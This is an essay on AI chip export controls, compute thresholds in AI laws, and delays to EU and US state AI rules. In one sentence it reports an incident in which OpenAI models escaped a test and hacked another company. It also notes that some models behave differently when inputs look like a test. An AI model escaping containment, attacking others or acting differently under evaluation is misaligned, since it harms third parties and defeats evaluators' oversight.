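In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export licensing agency, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The rule used a measure of performance, later named total processing performance (TPP), that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The limit was 4,800, a little below the 4,992 of Nvidia's older A100.

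The restriction applied only if a chip could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. This was an attempt to deal with clustering, since developers train large AI models on thousands of linked chips. But Nvidia could avoid the restriction by slowing only the links, and within weeks it was offering China the A800, an A100 with links limited to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, a similar version of the H100, followed in 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

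The government closed this gap after a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link-speed test, so the A800 and H800 needed licences. It also added a measure called performance density, TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop companies from getting round the limit by selling many small chips. Exporters had to at least notify the government about chips of medium density with a TPP of 2,400 or more.

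Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a TPP of about 2,370. The H20 was much worse than the H100 for training, but its memory was faster, moving 4 terabytes per second compared with 3.35. TPP doesn't measure memory speed, which matters a great deal for using a finished model because the model has to read its billions of numbers from memory repeatedly as it writes text.

Whether this was evasion is debatable. Nvidia followed the published rules, and officials presumably wanted China to get slower chips than everyone else. The H20 fits that aim better than the A800, which lost none of its processing speed. But for both chips, Nvidia knew the exact limit and controlled the quantity being limited, as Tesla did with its 200,000th car.

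### Permissions for the H20 and the H200

The Trump administration stopped exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The reversal led to few sales because the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying. Nvidia reported about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter, out of $57 billion in revenue, in its *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

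In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, whose TPP is more than six times that of the H20. The rule that followed in January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), left the old limits in place, so an H200 still needs a licence. But officials now judge each application on its merits, instead of presuming they will refuse it, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6.5 terabytes per second.

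The rule names two chips that qualify, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory speed of 6 terabytes per second, so the new limits are just above the specifications of a product the government had decided to allow. Officials likewise matched the limits to particular Intel servers in 1999 and 2002.

The drafters had learned from earlier rules in other ways. They limited memory speed as well as processing. They allowed only chips already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so no company could design a new chip to fit just below the limits. An American laboratory with no financial interest in the sale must test samples from each shipment, whereas GAO found that officials in 2001 had relied on what the industry told them. Exports of a chip to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States.

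These conditions still leave officials a lot of discretion. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people familiar with the matter, that the head of the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to speed up the approvals. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, brokered the H200 arrangement with Trump, and the government was to collect 25 per cent of the sales. The government therefore had a financial interest in approving licences, even though it also had a duty to refuse dangerous ones.

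China's government turned out to restrict H200 imports more tightly than the United States restricted exports. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China let in the first deliveries that August, to ByteDance and Tencent, under its own import licences. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

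Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, to China in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). In mid-November it announced that it was no longer shipping them. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. The US still permits these sales.

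### The limit on remote access

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting time on one in a data centre abroad. The United States restricted this in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides companies based in China, or in certain other countries, with more than 12 million TPP in total (about 760 H200s).

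This limit counts the combined power of many machines, which the computer controls of the 1990s did not. It also adds up the chips in linked data centres that work as one. Officials suspected that chips were being diverted through Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, so the same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to those countries, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

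The rule also formally ended a brief return to country tiers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, would have limited how much computing power most countries could import. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, but then took 18 months to repeal most of it. During that time exporters had to work out which parts still applied. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance explaining that Chinese companies' foreign branches still needed licences, because that requirement was older than the framework.

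Every change to the computer limits between 1993 and 2002 loosened them, but the government has changed the AI chip limits in both directions, tightening them in 2023, April 2025 and November 2026 and loosening them in July 2025 and January 2026. Lobbying can explain the looser rules but not the tighter ones, which Nvidia had good reason to oppose. One likely explanation is that many members of Congress now see AI chips as central to competition with China, so the industry has an organised opponent that computer makers mostly lacked. Who controls the rules within the government may also matter. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, although the bureau issued it.

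Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the new limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January. Morrison Foerster expects the 12 million figure and the method of adding up linked sites to be key issues for the industry. It also advises operators with several sites to consider separating their computing for Chinese customers from the rest, which might keep some of them below the limit.

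## AI laws that apply above a training-compute threshold

Export officials in the 1990s only had to allow for computers getting faster. Lawmakers who set a training-compute threshold must also allow for developers needing fewer operations each year to reach a given level of ability. So whether a threshold has become too low or too high depends on which models lawmakers meant it to cover.

### How the EU classifies a model

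Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, face the heaviest duties when their models have "systemic risk". They must test these models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. Providers of other general-purpose models mostly have to supply documents, such as a summary of the training data.

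A model belongs to the stricter class if it has "high impact capabilities", according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, an official copy of the law as it stood in July 2026. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the test changes as those models improve. A model that took more than 10^25 operations to train is presumed to have such capabilities, and its provider has to persuade the Commission that the stricter duties should not apply.

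The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will cross, so the notice may be due before training ends. With the notice, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), this argument must rest on what the model can do. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

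The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 FLOP threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the list of factors the Commission must consider, starting with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the size and quality of the training data. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a less advanced model may still pose systemic risk because of its reach, or because of scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks.

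A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only if it gives new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk, though it may withhold trade secrets. The list matters because providers calculate their own training compute, and outsiders otherwise have little chance of noticing an unreported large model.

### Pressure to raise the EU's number

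France and Germany pushed in 2025 for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Both had already argued in late 2023, while the Act was still under negotiation, for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for such models. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his warnings about AI risk, also supported revising the threshold and giving providers a way to rebut the classification. People who agree that the threshold is out of date may still disagree about whether to raise or lower it.

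The Commission planned to brief governments that September. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note in February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. By April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses but did not change the threshold. As of early December 2026, the Commission appears not to have changed it either.

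The European Commission could raise the threshold fairly easily. It can do so by a delegated act, a measure that it writes itself and that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of national governments objects within a few months. No legislature has to vote for the change, so the threshold is easier to revise than a date in the Act. But if the Commission does nothing, the threshold stays at 10^25 and models above it remain covered. Firms that want relief therefore need a decision from the Commission, which they have so far failed to get.

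Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons. The Commission could use this provision to justify moving the compute threshold in either direction. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while better hardware is a reason to raise it, because firms nowhere near the frontier can then afford 10^25 operations.

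There is also a respectable administrative case for an increase. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported. The unit that evaluates them had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If Kumar and Manning's forecast of 103 to 306 models above the threshold by the end of 2028 is right, and the unit does not grow, each employee will have between three and eight models to watch. Regulators who spread themselves that thinly may miss the few models that matter. (The Commission could also hire more people.)

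### The American 10^26

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and to share their safety test results. No known model had used that much compute at the time. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, since a specialised model could be dangerous with much less compute. The Commerce Department could update these thresholds without asking Congress, but it never did, because President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

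The threshold of 10^26 training operations remains in state law. California's legislature used it in a 2024 bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, partly because smaller models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill singled out. In 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, have the most extensive duties. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments for each new frontier model.

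New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed that December, also uses a threshold of 10^26 training operations and, after amendments, $500 million in revenue. It takes effect in January 2027 and creates a state office to oversee developers and report every year. Illinois has since adopted the same compute threshold and a revenue test.

| | EU AI Act | Biden's order | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
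| Training compute | 10^25 | 10^26 (10^23 for biology) | 10^26 |
| Revenue test | None | None | $500 million for the fullest duties |
| Who can change the number | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The Commerce Department | The legislature |
| Can officials add one model below it? | Yes | Only by redefining the class | No |

California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. The department has to favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. But the legislature has to pass a new law to adopt any recommendation, so the 10^26 threshold stays if legislators do nothing. The 2024 bill would have let a state agency reset the threshold without a new law.

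### How a fixed number drifts

Ho and colleagues estimated that developers become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, if training a model takes *C* operations now, training an equally capable one will take *C*/6^*t* operations after *t* years. After two years, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using 10^26/36, or about 2.8 × 10^24, which is below both the American and EU thresholds. Matching a model trained with 10^25 operations would take about 2.8 × 10^23.

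The result depends heavily on the rate, which nobody knows precisely.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations to match a 10^26 model after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 |

Even at the slowest rate in the table, the American threshold becomes about nine times looser in two years. The calculation also relies only on test scores, which overstates the ability of small models trained on a larger model's answers, because they often do better on tests than on unfamiliar work.

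Meanwhile, the largest developers keep using more compute. If a company's training compute grows fourfold a year, it will go from 10^25 to 10^26 operations in about 20 months, and its models will be far more capable than the drafters of a 10^26 rule had in mind. A fixed threshold therefore becomes stricter for firms that keep increasing their compute and looser for firms that only match last year's best model. Unlike the computer limits of the 1990s, which only became stricter when nobody changed them, a compute threshold for AI also loses some of its coverage.

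### What Anthropic's disclosure means for the states

Some frontier models already fall below the compute threshold. In a post on 4 December 2026, Kaplan wrote that most of the year's Claude models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that many took "considerably less" (quoted in backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong). The total includes the later stages of training, so a narrow definition of training does not explain why the models fall below the threshold.

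This probably does not free Anthropic from California's law. The law covers any developer that has trained even one model above the threshold, and the disclosure says only that "most" models were below it. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same thread, read this wording as consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. But the law requires a report before release only for new models trained above the threshold, so Anthropic could lawfully release one of the most capable models available without a report if training it took fewer than 10^26 operations. A competitor whose models all stayed below the threshold would have no duties under the law, whatever its revenue. New York and Illinois use the same threshold, so their laws have the same gap.

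In a statement reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish similarly warned that a 10^26 threshold could miss quite capable models. He said that reliance on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In that incident, in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked another company. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers.

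A rough calculation supports the new figure of 10^25 operations. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. If training efficiency has improved sixfold a year since then, a developer could use about 1.2 × 10^25 operations by December 2026 to match a model trained with 10^26 operations in the month of the signing. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would therefore roughly restore the coverage that the law had when it passed. At the same rate, further efficiency gains would offset the tenfold cut in about 15 months.

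David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, opposes the change. In October he objected to a federal bill, drafted by Anthropic, that classes models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. In his view the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he added that the threshold was about 100 times lower than the 10^27 operations of the leading models, and that compliance costs would favour rich laboratories over small ones, as EconoTimes reported in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

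Anthropic's disclosure four days later undercut the first of these points, because some frontier models were evidently trained with well under 10^27 operations. The second objection is better, because computing gets cheaper, and in a few years many start-ups that pose no unusual danger may be able to afford 10^25 operations. A revenue test like California's would solve most of that problem. It would also exempt a small company that builds something dangerous, but a legislature has to decide how much of that risk to accept wherever it sets the compute threshold.

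Stigler's theory of regulation would suggest that Anthropic is trying to burden its competitors, and a large company can bear the paperwork more easily. However, McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he thinks it trains more efficiently. In June, Anthropic also called for governments to have the power to block risky models, presumably including its own (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August, after the Hugging Face hack, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Firms that fear a disaster, or a harsher law after one, may want more regulation than the lobbying models predict.

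### Counting the operations

The established methods for counting operations don't always agree. The usual shortcut is to multiply the number of parameters a model uses at each step by the number of tokens (pieces of words) in its training data, then by six. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters at each step and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

An inspector could instead estimate training compute from chip use, which DeepSeek reported as 2.788 million chip-hours. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their top speed for 16-bit arithmetic, they performed 4.0 × 10^24 operations. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chips can process twice as fast. At 40 per cent of that speed, the total is 7.9 × 10^24. All three estimates are below the EU's threshold, but the largest is 2.4 times the smallest, so for a model near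 the threshold the choice of method could decide whether the law applied.

The two American definitions count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. The US limits on chip exports multiply speed by the number of bits, so the same government has counted operations in two different ways. Counting every operation equally is simpler, but it makes the total a poorer measure of how much hardware the developer needed.

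Outsiders make larger errors because they have to guess most of the inputs. Nesov had put Anthropic's Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 operations, about 50,000 chips' worth. After the disclosure, he revised his guess to about half as many chips and suggested that the company might have used 16-bit numbers instead of the 8-bit ones he had assumed. He is careful and explains his assumptions, but his estimate was still at least three times too high for any of these models that fell under 10^26. A regulator without access to the company's records would have the same trouble.

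Lawmakers also have to decide which operations count toward a model's total. California counts the first training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores. Distillation, which trains a small model on a large model's answers, is harder to handle. Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10^26 operations to train the large model and 10^25 to train the small one. If only the second run counts, the small model is below the American threshold, although its abilities came largely from the first. New York's legislature tried to close this gap in its original 2025 bill, which covered models distilled from frontier models if the computing cost more than $5 million. At a lower level of compute, the Commission's guidelines still treat an efficient variant of a larger model as general-purpose if the larger one was, according to Technology's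 Legal Edge.

### Compute or capability tests

Compute thresholds still have an advantage over capability tests because a developer can estimate compute before training. The law can apply from that point, so a company can't avoid it by keeping a model for internal use. Compute is also harder to understate by accident than capability. A tester who sets too few tasks or gives the model poor tools will underestimate its capability, and some models behave differently when their inputs look like a test.

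Capability tests have got better at dealing with saturation, which happens when the best models all pass a test. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains an index that Anthropic adapted from Ho and colleagues' method. The index combines many tests of different difficulty on a single scale. A model need not take every test, and testers can add harder ones without starting a new scale. Such an index would suit a legal threshold better than a pass mark on any single test. But it measures general ability, and lawmakers mostly care about particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

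Pretraining loss, which Kaplan discussed as a third measure, falls somewhere between the two. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a METR employee calls it a better guide than compute alone because gains in efficiency account for so much recent progress. Cotra and Denain (2026) show what compute can miss in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss across 13 OpenAI models had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than between 2022 and the start of 2026, so a legislator who had extrapolated from the earlier years would have been badly wrong within months.

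Loss doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining, however. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A legal limit on loss would encourage developers to do more of their training after pretraining. OpenAI also measured loss on its own computer code, so its figures can't be compared directly with another company's.

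The better arrangement is probably a low compute threshold with an exemption for models shown to be harmless. The developer of a weak model above the threshold has to do some unnecessary paperwork until it can show that the duties should not apply, but officials may learn of a dangerous model below the threshold only after something has gone wrong. The EU's system comes close to this arrangement, since a provider can contest the presumption that its model is risky enough to regulate, and the Commission can designate dangerous models below the threshold. California's law has neither provision, so whether it covers a model depends only on the compute threshold.

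Letting providers contest their classification works only if officials can check what providers tell them. A provider that contests has a strong incentive to run easy tests, much like the industry in Ravikumar and colleagues' model that hides its falling costs. A 2026 EU regulation lets the Commission specify what access a provider must give and how soon, and sets out how the Commission can bring in independent experts. It will need them because it has only 36 staff for this work.

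After Anthropic's disclosure, backslashN raised a deeper worry about compute. Many proposed international agreements rely on monitoring large computing clusters, and they would fail if developers could build dangerous models on small ones. Nesov fairly replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities turn out to need. But by his own guesses, improvements made in 2026 may already have cut the compute needed to match Fable 5.0 from 3 × 10^26 operations to about 10^26.

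### Updating the number or hollowing out the rule

Whether raising a threshold is consistent with the original promise depends first on whether the rule is meant to cover the most advanced models or dangerous ones.

If the aim is to monitor frontier models, the threshold should rise as the frontier advances. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year, while a fixed threshold would cover more each year. The relative threshold would rise automatically, so no firm would have to lobby for an increase. But setting it requires knowing the size of the largest run, which companies usually keep secret, and an efficient developer could reach the frontier with less than a tenth of that run's compute.

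If the aim is to prevent particular harms, the case for raising the compute threshold is much weaker. A model that can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen does not become safer because a stronger model appears. Defences may have improved, and if people can already download several such models, regulating one more may achieve little. Those are reasons to relax the rule, but they require evidence about the harm, which a count of models above the threshold does not provide.

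The EU's AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, but it also applies to any model whose risks are great enough. Raising the compute threshold would be a fair update if the Commission first published what the newly exempt models can do and kept the power to bring individual ones back under the rules. It would look more like regulatory capture if the main reason were the burden on local firms, which France and Germany cited, because that burden has nothing to do with how dangerous a model is.

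The Commission's plans for 2026 are a little worrying. The internal note listed the compute threshold as a priority and the criteria for systemic risk among the items to set aside, though it was unclear whether that meant dropping them for the year. The Commission uses those criteria to designate models below the threshold. If it raised the threshold to 10^26 and left the criteria as they are, most of the Claude models of 2026 would lose the presumption of systemic risk, including some that had advanced the frontier, and officials would have to justify designating each one individually.

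## Delays, waivers and temporary bans on state AI laws

The EU has not changed its compute threshold so far, but in July 2026 it postponed the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, less than four weeks before most of them were due to apply. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants, scoring loan applications or checking travellers at borders. Others are part of products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices and toys.

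The table compares the original dates with those in the Commission's November 2025 proposal and in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026.

| Rule | Original date | Commission's proposal | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses | 2 August 2026 | Six months after a finding that standards or other support were ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
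| High-risk products | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after the finding, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
| Enforcement against providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | No change | No change |

Governments usually grant such concessions because an industry is not ready, but here the public authorities were late too. European standards bodies had not finished the harmonised standards, technical specifications that a company can follow to be presumed compliant. Without them, each company would have had to work out for itself what the Act's general requirements meant. Some governments had not named the authorities to enforce the rules. The Commission had also missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, as Denmark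 pointed out in the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026).

Companies had lobbied for a delay as well. Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) attributes the changes to "sustained industry pressure" and doubts that the EU would publish its guidance in time. Euronews (2025) reported that a Commission official told members of the European Parliament in September 2025 that an overall moratorium was "not on the table". The Commission proposed this narrower delay two months later.

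### Why legislators chose dates

The Commission's proposal set latest dates for the rules to apply, so they would not have been delayed forever if the official finding never came. The finding could only bring the rules forward, and for high-risk uses it would have done so only if the Commission made it before 2 June 2027.

Legislators dropped the readiness finding and kept the latest dates. Germany argued that the Commission's plan would add complexity and prolong uncertainty. If the finding stayed, Germany wanted clear criteria for readiness and a stronger say for national governments, which would enforce most of the rules. Denmark, Estonia, Ireland and Sweden also preferred fixed dates. The Parliament's committees backed fixed dates by 101 votes to 9 to provide "predictability and legal certainty", according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial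 intelligence*.

The argument for certainty is sound, because six months is short notice for a company that has to redesign a product and document how it works. But legislators could have provided that certainty without choosing the latest dates proposed. Germany had suggested a fixed 12-month extension for both groups, which would have started the rules for high-risk uses in August 2027. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that by choosing December, legislators ruled out an earlier start, which the Commission's plan would have allowed.

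Industry groups disagreed about what should trigger the start of the rules. According to the European Parliament's research service, CCIA Europe, which represents large technology companies, asked for the two dates that became law. SME United, which represents small firms, wanted the start tied to the availability of standards and official guidance. Telecoms operators wanted the rules to start a year after the standards were in place. Without a latest date, that would have let slow standards bodies postpone the law indefinitely. Small firms probably depend more on standards because they can't afford as many lawyers to interpret the law without them. CCIA Europe's success is weak evidence of regulatory capture, since the Commission had already proposed the dates and several governments wanted them for their own reasons.

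Austria instead suggested starting the rules in August 2026 as planned and postponing only the penalties. Regulators could then have advised companies and told them to correct problems while the standards bodies finished their work.

### A temporary delay with lasting exemptions

The delay will also have effects after December 2027, because the AI Act mostly exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules start. For example, a company that begins selling a recruitment system in November 2027 can keep selling new copies without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the delay gives companies another 16 months to qualify for it.

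Spain objected that this left such systems "devoid of effective regulatory oversight" and proposed that they all comply by August 2030. The final law sets that deadline only for systems intended for public authorities. Many companies will probably lose the exemption sooner because they update AI software often, but they can dispute whether an update is a significant change.

If the EU had not adopted the amendments by 2 August 2026, the original dates would have applied, according to Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI*. This default favored opponents of the delay, but it did not help them much because few legislators wanted to enforce rules before the standards existed. Parliament approved the amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The amendments also banned "nudifier" apps, which create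 fake intimate images of real people, so the vote does not measure support for the delay alone.

Several governments objected more strongly to delaying the requirement to mark AI-generated content. Poland called the original date a "red line", and Austria, Belgium, Greece and Spain also opposed a six-month grace period. They got it shortened to four months. The grace period was due to end on 2 December 2026, which is too recent to show whether companies are complying.

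There was a good case for some delay because the missing standards were a documented problem that companies could not solve themselves. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. But it did no separate impact assessment, because it considered the amendments technical, so it did not weigh those savings against the harm the rules might have prevented during the delay.

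The same problem could recur. Under the new law's preamble, the Commission should have support ready "in due time" to avoid further delays, but the law does not require the standards bodies to finish. The EU took almost eight months to adopt this postponement after it was proposed. To postpone the December 2027 date at that pace, the Commission would have to make a proposal by about April 2027, so the state of the standards that spring will be an early sign of whether another delay is likely.

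There is also pressure to change the rules themselves. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time".

### The grace period that ended on schedule

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. That grace period ended as planned on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

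Legislators could easily have extended it, because they were already amending the Act. CCIA pressed for relief for these models, complaining that the Commission's proposal had missed the chance to raise the "outdated compute threshold" (Euronews, 2025), but legislators did not raise the threshold.

One likely reason is that the authorities were ready. The Commission was already the sole enforcer for these models, and in July 2025 it had published a code of practice that providers could follow. The design probably helped too. This grace period suspended penalties but not duties, so companies that already complied had little to lose when it ended. Austria later suggested a similar approach for high-risk systems. Politics may also have mattered, since most of the largest providers are American and have less support in European parliaments than local manufacturers do. We can't tell from one case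 how much each of these factors mattered.

The Commission gained its powers on that date but might not use them. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### A ten-year ban on state AI laws

In the United States, the main dispute has been about whether states may regulate AI at all. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The states would then have regained their powers unless Congress extended the ban. The bill created no federal duties to replace the state laws and required no review of whether the industry still needed the ban.

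In the Senate, supporters rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money to satisfy the rules for budget bills, and then offered to shorten it to five years. The compromise failed, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That count overstates the opposition, because even Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's leading supporter, voted to remove it once he had lost. Still, the opposition was broad and included Republican governors and state attorneys general from both parties.

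Like the sponsors of earlier exemptions, supporters of the ban put it in a bill that Congress was under great pressure to pass. The ban failed partly because senators can force votes on amendments to this kind of budget bill, so opponents could reject the ban without rejecting the budget. Opponents of the spaceflight extension did not have that choice in December 2024.

Supporters tried again in late 2025 through the annual defence bill and failed. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. His order can't suspend a state law by itself, but it has no end date and did not need a vote in Congress.

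### Preemption and federal duties that end together

The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026, would combine preemption of state AI laws with federal duties for AI companies. Both would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. If they expired, states could regulate again.

This is better for the public than the 2025 ban, which offered nothing in return for the states' powers. It also gives both sides a reason to negotiate before the end date, because companies would want to keep a single national rule and supporters of regulation would want to keep the federal duties.

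What each side could get in a renewal deal depends on what the states would do after a lapse. A state law that Congress has preempted normally stays on the books, so California could resume enforcing its existing AI law. If strict state laws would take effect again, companies might accept stronger federal duties in exchange for renewal. But if few states had such laws, companies might be happy to let everything lapse.

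Preemption would probably weaken the states' position over time. Legislators would have little reason to spend three years improving laws their states can't enforce, and state agencies would have trouble keeping specialist staff. States could reduce this problem by passing laws that take effect when preemption ends.

### Waivers for individual companies

The SANDBOX Act, which Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let a company ask the White House's science and technology office to waive or modify a federal rule that stood in the way of its AI product. It would not affect state laws. The company would have to describe the risks and how it would reduce them. If the agency responsible for the rule did not respond within 90 days, the request would be treated as approved. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to the White House office.

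Each waiver would last two years, and officials could renew it for up to ten years in total. Agency inaction would make it easier for a company to get its first waiver, but the full rule would return when the waiver expired unless officials renewed it.

| | Ten-year ban | Great American AI Act draft | SANDBOX Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would end | The ban on enforcing state laws | Preemption and federal duties | One company's waiver |
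| When | After ten years | After three years | After two years, or up to ten with renewals |
| Who could renew it | Congress | Congress | Executive officials |
| Default at the end | States enforce their laws again | States regain their powers and federal duties end | The full federal rule returns |
| Position in December 2026 | Removed from the budget bill in July 2025 | Apparently not enacted | Apparently not enacted |

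Waivers have an advantage over a general exemption because officials can see how one product performs before deciding whether to continue. But the officials who judge a renewal may be the ones who approved the original waiver, and few people outside the company would follow the decision. The ten-year limit is useful because, like the eight-year limit on trade safeguards, it stops officials from granting renewals forever. Congress could still relax the rule itself before the ten years are up.

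Any bill that the current Congress has not passed will die when its term ends on 3 January 2027, and a sponsor would have to reintroduce it.

A 2024 Utah law lets the state reduce penalties or relax rules for AI companies that agree to test their products under supervision. The law, which also requires some businesses to disclose their use of AI, was due to expire in May 2025, but legislators extended it to July 2027.

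### Colorado's law that never started

In May 2024 Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. From 1 February 2026, it would have required developers and users of these systems to take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations and urged legislators to revise it before that date.

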